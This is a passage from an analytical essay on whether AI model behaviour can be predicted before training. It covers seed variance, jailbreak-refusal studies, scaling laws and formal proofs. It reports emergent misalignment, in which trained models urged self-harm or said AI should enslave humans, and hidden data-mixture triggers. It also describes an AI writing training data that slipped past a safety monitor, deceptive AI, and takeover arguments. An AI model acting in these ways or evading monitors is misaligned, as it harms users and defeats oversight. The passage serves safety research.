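Every run in those BERT experiments began from a pretrained network, so they don't show what happens when developers repeat the pretraining as well. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was mostly similar from seed to seed, and the models went through the same phases of learning at about the same time, which helps in predicting average performance.

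The answers to individual questions were less consistent. Agreement ended at about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is agreement at chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models choose among four answers and would agree 25% of the time by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5% of the questions. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were also outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

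In the newest study of this kind, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 one-billion-weight models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then sent each of these models 3,212 prompts designed to get it to answer a harmful request, sampled 20 replies to each prompt, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

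The table shows how closely two models' failures matched, prompt by prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that they had the same pattern of failures.

| What the two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data with a different seed changed the pattern of refusals almost as much as switching to different data did. The researchers also repeated one run twice from its own seed. The models from those three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same data. The two repeats used the same kind of hardware and the same software, but their correlation was still only 0.851. Adding the seed to the specification would have done little to determine which prompts these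 models refused.

How often a model failed overall depended more on the data, which accounted for an estimated 49% of the variation between models. The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the order of the safety examples for 19%, though all three estimates are rough. So a developer with a record of similar runs might be able to estimate how often the next model will fail to refuse. But the claim imagined earlier, that Anthropic's next model will refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, is about every such request, and these results suggest that a test of the previous model is a poor guide to which requests the next one will fail to refuse.

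The largest commercial models may behave differently, and repeating their pretraining would be expensive. Chang and colleagues mention that other researchers trained ten models of 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours of processor time. In Chang and colleagues' own study, sharing a run made slightly less difference at 1 billion weights than at 150 or 300 million, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

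Developers can sometimes change a recipe so that its runs differ less. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model using six seeds and 460 hours of clearly recorded audiobooks. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on similar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from a wider range of speakers. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice. In 23 of 30 comparisons at 460 hours, the seed affected differences between groups of speakers more than a major design choice did. With 960 hours of more varied speech, this was true in only 6. The extra data reduced the differences between runs but did not remove them, and the study can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

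### Training data with effects that nobody asked for

Developers also can't reliably tell what each ingredient of a recipe does, which makes variation between runs a bigger problem. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. In the original experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then encouraged users to harm themselves or declared that AI should enslave humans. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that the researchers surveyed experts before publishing, and the experts had not expected this.

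The context of the examples mattered as much as the code. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the experiments, the speaker says the effect disappeared when the training examples contained secure code, and basically disappeared when the code was insecure but the user had asked for insecure code. Someone who inspected only the code could not have told this second dataset from the one that caused misalignment. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment in many kinds of models, sometimes with innocuous data, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rate depends on the data, the model and the training setup.

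Screening the data can miss this too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that would pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. The Claude model succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

A month later, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that training data with almost no effect alone can have a large effect when combined with other data. They told a model to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which it did using only numbers. They then trained a second model, starting from the same weights, on 5,000 of these lists. It never answered ordinary questions in German. They trained another on the same 5,000 lists plus 100,000 lists for other users, which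 the first model had written without the German instruction. This model answered in German for 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

Extra training time did not explain the result, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. The effect also doesn't depend on hidden traces from another model, because it appeared with outdated bird names copied from an 1838 book. Adding modern names to the old ones raised the share of 19th-century-style answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, adding harmless examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt resembled the one used with the cheating examples. The rate under a normal prompt did not change.

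Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression. As a toy version, suppose a model predicts how German an answer should be from two features, the number task and the name Michael. The task is more prominent, so it has a value of 3 when present, while the name has a value of 1. The prediction is 3a + b, where a and b are the weights on the task and the name, and training tends to keep the weights small.

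- With only Michael's lists, the model needs 3a + b = 1. The solution with the smallest a² + b² is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. For an ordinary question that mentions Michael, the task is absent, so the prediction is only 0.1.
- The other users' lists add the condition 3a = 0, because the task is present and the answers should not be German. Now a = 0 and b = 1, and the same question gets a prediction of 1.

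The clean examples rule out the task as the explanation, which leaves the name. A developer who finds each dataset harmless on its own has not shown that the mixture is harmless. The designers of the American spectrum auctions had a similar problem with rules that affected one another, so they tested the whole package. Most of these experiments used a model of 8 billion weights or fewer and data that the researchers had built for the purpose, so they don't show how often such mixtures occur by accident.

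An unintended effect can also be predictable in direction but not in size. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a certain style also made its answers more stereotyped, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points across three seeds. Only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero, so the consistency in direction is also tentative.

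### Predicting a network from its task

Simon thought that people can often use a well-adapted system's goal and surroundings to predict what it will do, without looking inside it. Trained networks are a good test of this idea because training adapts them closely to a task, and researchers can train many networks on the same task.

The idea works for questions like those in training. Anyone who had seen one of the 100 BERT runs could have predicted the score of every other run to within about a point. The idea fails on the swapped sentences, where the prediction depends on how one describes the goal. The networks should have handled the swaps if the goal was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but counting shared words would be enough if the goal was only to score well on the training examples. The narrower description is accurate because the optimizer responds only to the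 score, and that description doesn't determine how the networks behave on swaps.

Simon also expected a system's inner limits to appear when its surroundings become more demanding. But swapping a subject and an object isn't demanding, at least for people. The speech study helps separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The standard deviation between seeds, as a share of the average error rate, was 1.1% on easy audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty explains part of the increase, but most of it comes from the change to a different kind of recording.

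This makes networks harder to test than bridges. Engineers can test a bridge near its limit and infer that it will hold lighter loads. But a network that does well on hard questions of a familiar kind may still fail on easy questions of an unfamiliar kind.

The model that spoke German to Michael is a stranger case, because its task was to continue lists of numbers, which doesn't call for German. Simon's method predicts what a system must do to succeed, so it can't predict a habit that the model picked up from its training data but that serves no purpose.

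### Why a behaviour standard is not a specification

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both documents describe how the company wants its models to behave, including when instructions conflict. In a design claim, both are requirements, despite the Model Spec's name. A specification has to be complete enough to build from, and nobody could train a model from either document alone.

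Software specifications often describe behaviour, as Jackson's did for the lift, but a programmer can write code to meet the specification and work out from the code that it will. A developer who wants a model to be honest can't work out which weights would make it so, and has to train a model to see whether it is.

Treating a behaviour standard as the specification would also make the design claim trivially true, because "models that behave as the constitution describes will behave as the constitution describes" holds whatever anyone trains. For these models, the specification S is the training recipe, and the property P is the behaviour the standard describes. Developers may follow the recipe exactly and still get a model that breaks a rule in the Model Spec.

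A developer can make such a document part of the training recipe, for instance by using it to write sample answers or to score the model's replies. Doing so may well raise the chance that a run produces the behaviour, but the document's effect has to be tested by experiment, like that of any other data.

Behaviour standards are still valuable for the measure premise. Like NACA's flying requirements, a good one can make a vague wish such as "helpful but safe" definite enough to test. But an aircraft designer could calculate the force per g from drawings before anyone built the aircraft, whereas no one can yet calculate from a training recipe how often the resulting model will break a given rule.

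### Whether AI is grown or built

People often describe this by saying that developers grow AI. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares training to growing a plant on a trellis. Developers choose the recipe, much as a gardener chooses the species and supplies water and light, but they can't predict the exact structure that results.

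Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draw a much darker conclusion. In *Resources for Chapter 2*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that AIs violate many of the assumptions people usually make about inventions. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they argue that a powerful AI produced in this way would probably pursue something strange that nobody intended, and that human extinction would be a side effect. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* gives a present-day example. After xAI told its Grok model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, the model made a series of antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said he tried to fix the problem by changing the instructions but found that it lay deeper in the model. MIRI says that in such cases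 developers can do no better than look for faults by trial and error and patch the ones they find.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They pointed out that developers can read every weight in a network, change any of them, and retrain the network, which nobody can do with a human brain. On this view, a network is a white box. Steven Byrnes discusses the terms "black box" and "white box" in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* and disputes their overall conclusion. He is pessimistic partly because he thinks competition and poor coordination could lead to a takeover even if there were an easy way to control AI.

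Both sides are partly right. Developers have complete access to the weights, but that alone doesn't tell them how the model works. Amodei reports that researchers found more than 30 million features, or patterns that stand for recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. Researchers can also change the features they find, which gives them forms of control that no gardener has over a plant. By strengthening one feature, Anthropic produced a version of Claude that was obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, who studies emergent misalignment, describes a similar "knob" for making a model more or less evil. Goodfire, a company that develops such methods, hopes they will lead to "intentional design".

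Retraining also works to some extent. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems look for training methods that would reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods reduced them significantly. Anthropic cautions that the tests only approximate misbehaviour in real use and that nobody checked whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

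Calling an AI model "grown" doesn't settle whether anyone can make reliable claims about it in advance. A farmer can predict a field of potatoes fairly well without having designed the potato, because people have planted the same variety many times. The largest AI models are harder to predict because each one is close to being the first of its kind.

Inspection and repair can help justify claims about unbuilt models if the developer includes them in the plan. Suppose that 70% of runs produce a safe model, that inspection finds 80% of the unsafe ones, and that repair fixes 90% of those and does no harm elsewhere. The procedure then produces a safe model with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 92%. Belrose and Pope's argument gives a reason to expect high success rates for inspection and repair. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect both rates to be low for a model clever enough to be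 dangerous, so the dispute is partly about rates that researchers can try to measure.

Researchers can test how well inspection works by hiding a fault in a model and seeing who finds it. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found such a fault, some with tools for examining the model's internals. The German habit would make a harder test, because it appears only when somebody mentions Michael and the inspectors would not know which name to try. Researchers could test repairs by training the repaired model on something else and checking whether the fault returns. Neither test would be conclusive if researchers used only planted faults, because a fault that arises in training may be harder to recognise.

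Developers could also write down, before each large run, how the model will behave in situations unlike its training data, and let outsiders score the predictions afterward. If the predictions stayed accurate as models became more capable, it would matter much less that nobody had designed the weights. Emergent misalignment surprised the experts, which counts against expecting such accuracy, but it is a single case and researchers now know to look for it. A public record of these predictions would be the most direct evidence for anyone deciding whether a company should start its next training run.

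## What can be known about a network before it is trained

Anyone predicting a model's behaviour before its training run has only the recipe and the results of earlier runs to go on. How much this tells them depends on the property. Some properties follow from the architecture, whatever weights the run produces. A network's average score at predicting text often follows a trend that developers can measure on smaller networks. Predicting most other behaviour would require a theory of what training does to the weights, and the exact theories cover networks much simpler than a chatbot.

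### Properties that hold for any weights

A convolution layer, a standard part of networks that recognise images, slides one small set of weights along its input. If the input is a row of numbers x and the layer has two weights, its output at position i is

yᵢ = w₁xᵢ + w₂xᵢ₊₁

Now shift the input one place to the right, so that x′ᵢ = xᵢ₋₁. The new output is

y′ᵢ = w₁x′ᵢ + w₂x′ᵢ₊₁ = w₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₂xᵢ = yᵢ₋₁

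This is the old output shifted one place to the right. Mathematicians say that the layer commutes with shifts, because shifting and then convolving gives the same result as convolving and then shifting. The derivation works for any w₁ and w₂, so a designer can rely on it before training. With weights of 2 and −1, for example:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output | 0, −1, −1, 6, 0, 0, 0 |
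| Shifted input | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0 |
| Output for the shifted input | 0, 0, −1, −1, 6, 0, 0 |

A network may lack this property even if every convolution layer has it, because many networks save computation by keeping only some of a layer's outputs. If the next step keeps the second, fourth and sixth values, it passes on −1, 6, 0 for the original input and 0, −1, 0 for the shifted one, so shifting the input removes the 6, which was the strongest signal.

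Transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, use a step called attention, which takes weighted averages, at each position in a text, of information from other positions. Causal masking sets the weight on every later position to exactly zero. However training goes, the model can't use the sixth word of a sentence, or anything after it, to predict the sixth word.

Designers can build in other guarantees by restricting the weights. In a monotonic network, they allow only positive weights and use only functions that never decrease. If such a network scores loan applications, a higher income can't lower an applicant's score as long as the other inputs stay the same.

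Designers can also limit how sensitive a network is to its input. If each layer can at most double the distance between two inputs, ten layers can multiply it by up to 1,024, a limit too loose to be much use. But if no layer can increase the distance, changing the input by 0.1 changes each score by at most 0.1. A classifier whose top score leads by 0.3 will then give the same answer, because the lead can shrink by at most 0.2. The designer knows the limit on sensitivity before training, but not how large the lead will be.

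The properties that a network's architecture guarantees before training are usually not the ones people care about, because they must hold for every setting of the weights. That includes the random weights at the start of training, when the network is useless, and weights that somebody has chosen in order to do harm. A developer could take a model that refuses to help with weapons and retrain it to help without changing its architecture, so the refusal can't follow from the architecture. There are exceptions when the architecture limits the outputs. A network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" can't explain how to make a weapon, though the same limit makes it unusable as an assistant.

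### Transformers with weights that people chose

A program called Tracr is evidence that networks are not hard to predict simply because they consist of huge numbers of weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes how it translates human-written programs into weights. The programs are written in RASP, a simple language based on the operations a transformer can perform. The result is a standard transformer without layer norm, a rescaling step.

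One of its example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input x, y, x, the answers are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. A transformer can do this by representing each x as 1 and each y as 0, then using attention to average these values with equal weights over every position so far. Anyone who understands these two steps can predict the network's answer to an input that nobody has tried.

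The weights of a compiled transformer are a specification in the ordinary sense, because someone assigned each one a function. An engineer can support the derivation premise by reasoning from the parts to the whole, as with any other program. The difficulty with trained networks therefore comes from how they get their weights.

Compiled transformers are also unusual in other ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they use only "hard" attention, in which each position is either selected or ignored, and often have more layers than they need. It describes a collection of 86 RASP programs with networks that are more like ordinary models. Researchers made these by training a compressed network so that changes to its internal values had the same effects as in the original, but someone then has to test whether the training worked.

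Tracr can't replace training for a chatbot, because somebody has to write the RASP program first. Nobody knows how to write one that can hold a conversation, so developers train networks to do it.

### Predicting the loss of a larger network

Developers often measure a language model's progress by its loss, also called log-perplexity, on text that it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to the next word, "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of this probability over every word in the text. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 40% the loss would be 0.92.

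A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the training run. The most common form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to completed training runs.

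The compute for a training run, C, is proportional to N times D. If developers always split it optimally between weights and data, the law becomes L = E + kC^(−γ). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys such fits, gives γ as about 0.154 in one case. With that exponent, using 100 times as much compute roughly halves the part of the loss above E.

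Suppose a developer has done three small runs and wants to predict a run with 10,000 times the compute of the largest:

| Compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.80 (predicted) |
| 100,000,000 | 0.70 (predicted) |

The loss fell by 0.80 and then by 0.40. If each drop is half the one before, the next two are 0.20 and 0.10, which gives a loss of 0.70 for the big run. Under this pattern, all later drops would total less than 0.10, so the loss would never go below 0.60.

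But suppose the third run had come out at 0.98, perhaps because of a lucky seed. The drops would then be 0.80 and 0.42, so the pattern would be that each drop is 52.5% of the one before, and the prediction would be 0.64. An error of 0.02 in one small run changes the prediction by almost three times as much.

Real predictions have been more accurate than this might suggest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted such a law to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was very close.

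The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. This is good evidence that a developer can sometimes make a justified, quantitative claim about a network that doesn't exist yet. But the evidence comes from one model and from a company that chose which predictions to publish.

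A developer also has to tune the small runs well. Every run has settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step in training, and small networks are very sensitive to them. Lourie and colleagues found that poor tuning had led several researchers to conclude that networks with fewer than 100 million weights don't follow reliable scaling laws. They fitted laws to networks of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. They could see one with 64 combinations, but needed 256 for it to be accurate.

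Even these carefully tuned laws could not be extrapolated far. When the researchers fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each size, the laws agreed closely near the data but gave very different values for the irreducible loss. This matters when a developer uses scaling laws to choose between two architectures. In one comparison, the architecture predicted to do better at very large sizes depended on whether the researchers assumed both had the same irreducible loss.

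### From loss to performance

The measure premise depends on whether a model's loss predicts the abilities people want from it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

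A model's success rate on a task can jump suddenly even when its underlying ability improves smoothly. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the task less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90% per step it will succeed 12% of the time, and at 98%, 67% of the time. A developer who measured only completed tasks would see almost no successes in small models and would have little basis for a forecast. Measuring single steps would help here, but according to the paper, the jump remains for some tasks whatever the measure.

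Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The researchers also compared two collections of training text to see which was better for answering questions about a conversation. Which one seemed better depended on whether they measured the loss on web pages or on computer code.

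The figure of 39% comes from one set of tasks and models, and the researchers say that better methods might make more tasks predictable. Other work, which Lourie and colleagues cite and partly confirm, found that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same, even if the architecture or settings change. A developer who changes only the architecture can therefore compare designs by their loss. This correspondence does not hold when the data changes, and developers often change their data.

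Loss is an especially poor guide to rare behaviour because it is an average. Suppose the test text contains a million words, 100 of which come from instructions for making a weapon. If a new model predicts those 100 words much better, so that its loss on each falls by 1, its overall loss falls by only 0.0001. Even a developer who forecast the overall loss perfectly could not tell from it whether the model could write the instructions or whether it would refuse to.

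### A trend that broke in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code from its own software. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that companies should use loss as a shared measure of progress and as part of their safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 37% each time. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 (40%), and a model at about 0.76 (47%) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

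Two days later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the old trend from February to late November would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02, but the actual rate implied about 0.12.

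This doesn't show that a scaling law failed. A scaling law relates loss to compute for a given recipe, while OpenAI's chart shows loss by date. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at about the same time. If so, the trend broke because the company changed both its recipe and its spending, and a law for any one recipe might have held throughout.

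Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, though the blog's author doubts it. OpenAI's models also don't all divide text into the same units, called tokens, and this affects the average loss per token. If a passage has a total loss of 90, the average is 0.90 with 100 tokens but 1.00 with 90, although the predictions are equally good.

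Training recipes change in ways that small runs may not reveal, and this matters most to anyone making claims about the next model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A new architecture might save only 10% of the compute in a small run but make training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested it only in the small run would underestimate the large model and might reject the architecture.

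A model can also improve substantially while its loss barely changes. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, the loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly the same. Most of the progress in that period came after pretraining, from methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect this later stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

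Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models with public weights and the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best public models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, even a perfect forecast of loss would miss a large part of the change in what models can do.

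A developer could also make the loss misleading on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives any word containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one such word in the test makes its average loss infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

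### Why propellers were easier

Scaling laws are a kind of parameter variation, like Durand and Lesley's propeller tests, but the propeller designers were in a better position. They could directly measure the quantity they wanted to know, which was thrust. A full-sized propeller was only about three times as wide as the model, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute. They could also test a few full-sized propellers in flight to measure the error and allow for it in later designs. An AI developer gets one such check per large run and has often changed the training recipe by the next run.

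The propeller rule also had better support than a scaling law does. Durand had physical reasons to expect propellers of the same shape to behave alike at the same V/nD. The exponents in a scaling law come from fitting a curve to earlier runs, so a developer can't tell from them what has to stay the same for the curve to continue. Propeller designers could also miss something, such as the speed of sound, but engineers understood the air well enough to work out why a fast propeller would depart from the rule, and at roughly what speed.

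### Deriving behaviour from the recipe

A theory of learning could supply what scaling laws lack, by deriving what a network will do from its recipe. For very simple networks, such theories exist. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. Suppose the right answer is always s times the input, and both weights start at the same small value. Write u for the product ab, which is what the network has learned so far. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the error is half the squared difference from the right answer, then training in very small steps changes the weights at these rates:

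da/dt = b(s − u) and db/dt = a(s − u)

Since a and b stay equal, it follows that

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

At first u is tiny, so it hardly changes. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. One can calculate this curve without training the network. If u starts at 0.001, it gets halfway to s at time 1.33 when s is 3, but not until time 3.45 when s is 1. A run that stopped at time 2 would have learned 98% of the stronger pattern and only 5% of the weaker one.

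Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for larger networks of this type in 2013. Their results explain why a network can seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. But these networks are linear, meaning each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so they can't learn that two words together mean something different from the sum of their separate meanings.

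Another theory covers nonlinear networks with extremely wide layers. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that training becomes simple enough to calculate as the layers become infinitely wide, if the starting weights are scaled in a certain way. The architecture determines a measure of how similar any two inputs are, and the trained network's answer to a new input depends on its similarity to the training examples. Suppose two training examples have answers of 1 and −1, and each has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other. If a new input has a similarity of 0.6 to the first example and 0.2 to the second, the network's average answer over random starts will be 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4.

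This is close to what an engineer would want, because the answer comes from the recipe alone. The theory is exact for networks whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training. The main criticism is that practical networks learn new ways of representing their inputs, which accounts for much of their usefulness. In a paper first released in 2018, Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach called training with a fixed measure "lazy training". They found that image networks trained this way did worse, and doubted that lazy training could explain the success of deep learning.

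Theorists have also tried to derive scaling laws. A rough version of one argument starts with a learner that answers each question by copying the most similar example it has seen. If questions vary along a single dimension, doubling the number of examples halves the typical distance to the nearest one. If they vary along d dimensions, halving that distance takes 2ᵈ times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many for ten dimensions and a million for twenty. The error then falls as a power of the amount of data, which is the form of a scaling law. *Explaining neural scaling laws* (2024), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, develops a more careful theory along these lines. But calculating the exponent this way requires knowing how many dimensions matter in human text, and nobody can determine that from a training recipe.

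Theory has been more useful for choosing training settings. The original transformer put its normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable size, after each main block of calculation. Later designers moved them before each block. Experimental results conflicted for almost three years, until Ruibin Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that the newer arrangement gives better-behaved gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, at the start of training. Theorists know much more about the weights at that point than after a million steps, because the recipe states how the program will choose the starting weights.

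Greg Yang and colleagues used a theory of wide networks to work out how a network's settings should change with its size, so that developers can tune a small network and use the results on a large one. Developers have used this method successfully, and it is similar to Durand's rule for scaling up propellers. But Lourie and colleagues found that larger networks are less sensitive to their settings. In their tests, 7.9% of the combinations of settings they tried came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Many methods of carrying settings over may therefore work fairly well, so a method's success is weaker evidence for the theory behind it than it first appears. Lourie and colleagues also tried to model how the effect of the settings changes with size, but they had no consistent success, and a model that ignored the change was already hard to beat.

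A developer cannot use any of these theories to predict whether a model will refuse a dangerous request. The theories describe the training data with a few numbers, such as the strength of a pattern or the number of dimensions, but whether a model refuses depends on the content of the data. A useful theory would have to take that content into account.

The toy explanation for the model that answered Michael in German does this on a very small scale. If the weights on the number task and the name both start at zero, gradient descent provably ends at the solution with the smallest weights, so the example's predictions follow from the recipe. But a different start can change the answer. If the weight on the name starts at 1 and the weight on the task starts at 0, the model already fits Michael's lists perfectly, so training on them changes nothing and the prediction is 1 instead of 0.1, even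 without the other users' lists.

Making the same calculation for a real language model would require knowing which features it uses, how prominent each one is and what weights it starts with. The features come from pretraining, so nobody can list them until it ends.

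## Assuring systems that contain trained networks

Engineers who put a trained network in an aircraft or a medical device can't calculate from the training recipe what the network will do. But they design the rest of the machine, and they can decide before training how to check the network and what will happen if it fails. Researchers and regulators have tried to recover a design claim this way, and their methods repair different premises of the argument.

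### Proofs about finished weights

When a training run ends, the weights specify the network completely, and developers can copy them exactly. An engineer can then try to support the derivation premise in the ordinary way, by reasoning from the weights to what every copy will do.

The simplest proof is to try every possible input, which takes far too long for most networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the network works. The study trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a different seed, to pick out the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A computer can check all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists, but there would be about 10¹⁸ if each list had ten numbers.

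The researchers found that the single attention step in each network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one less than it. In the list 3, 49, 50, 12, for example, the 50 gets about 77% of the weight and the 49 gets nearly all the rest. The network then copies the number with the most weight to its output.

The proofs have two parts. The researchers first proved that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of a network with this architecture, whatever its weights. Then they ran the program on one network's weights to get a figure that the network's accuracy can't be below. They wrote 102 versions of the program, which use different amounts of the explanation. Three of them show the trade-off:

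| How the program works | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every list | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Splits the network into its main parts and checks each one exhaustively | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also uses the explanation of how attention finds the largest number | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to assume the worst about anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and ten small effects could each change that lead by 0.1. If the effects are independent, they will mostly cancel and typically change the lead by about 0.3. But a proof that doesn't explain them has to allow for a change of 1, so it can't guarantee the answer. Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to short proofs. Even in a one-layer network, one of their worst-case figures for an error was orders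 of magnitude larger than the actual error. Their networks also lacked several standard components of a language model.

The method works for any property with a mathematical definition. "The largest number" has an exact definition, but nobody has one for "help with making a weapon", so the measure premise would remain a problem even if the proofs worked for large models. For now, the method may be more useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful account of a network leads to a higher guarantee and a shorter proof.

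### What a check can justify before training

A program that needs the weights can't be run until training is over, but the first part of the proof by Gross and colleagues covers every network with the architecture, including those not yet trained. Gross and colleagues also cite a theorem that training by gradient descent will produce a particular copying mechanism in a much simplified two-layer transformer.

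Suppose a developer decides in advance to release a network only if the program guarantees an accuracy of at least 90%. The claim "every network we release will be right on at least 90% of lists" is then justified before the first training run. The developer can't prove that any network will pass, but earlier runs are good evidence that one will. The guarantees from the second program in the table had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across the 151 networks, so the next network would almost certainly pass.

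The claim has changed from "this recipe produces networks with property P" to "this recipe, followed by this check, releases only networks with property P". The new claim is only as reliable as the check. If the check requires a valid proof that the network has P, a developer can retrain as often as necessary until a network passes, because a network without P never will. A test on a sample of cases doesn't give this guarantee, because a network without P can pass it by luck.

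### Putting a designed gate around the network

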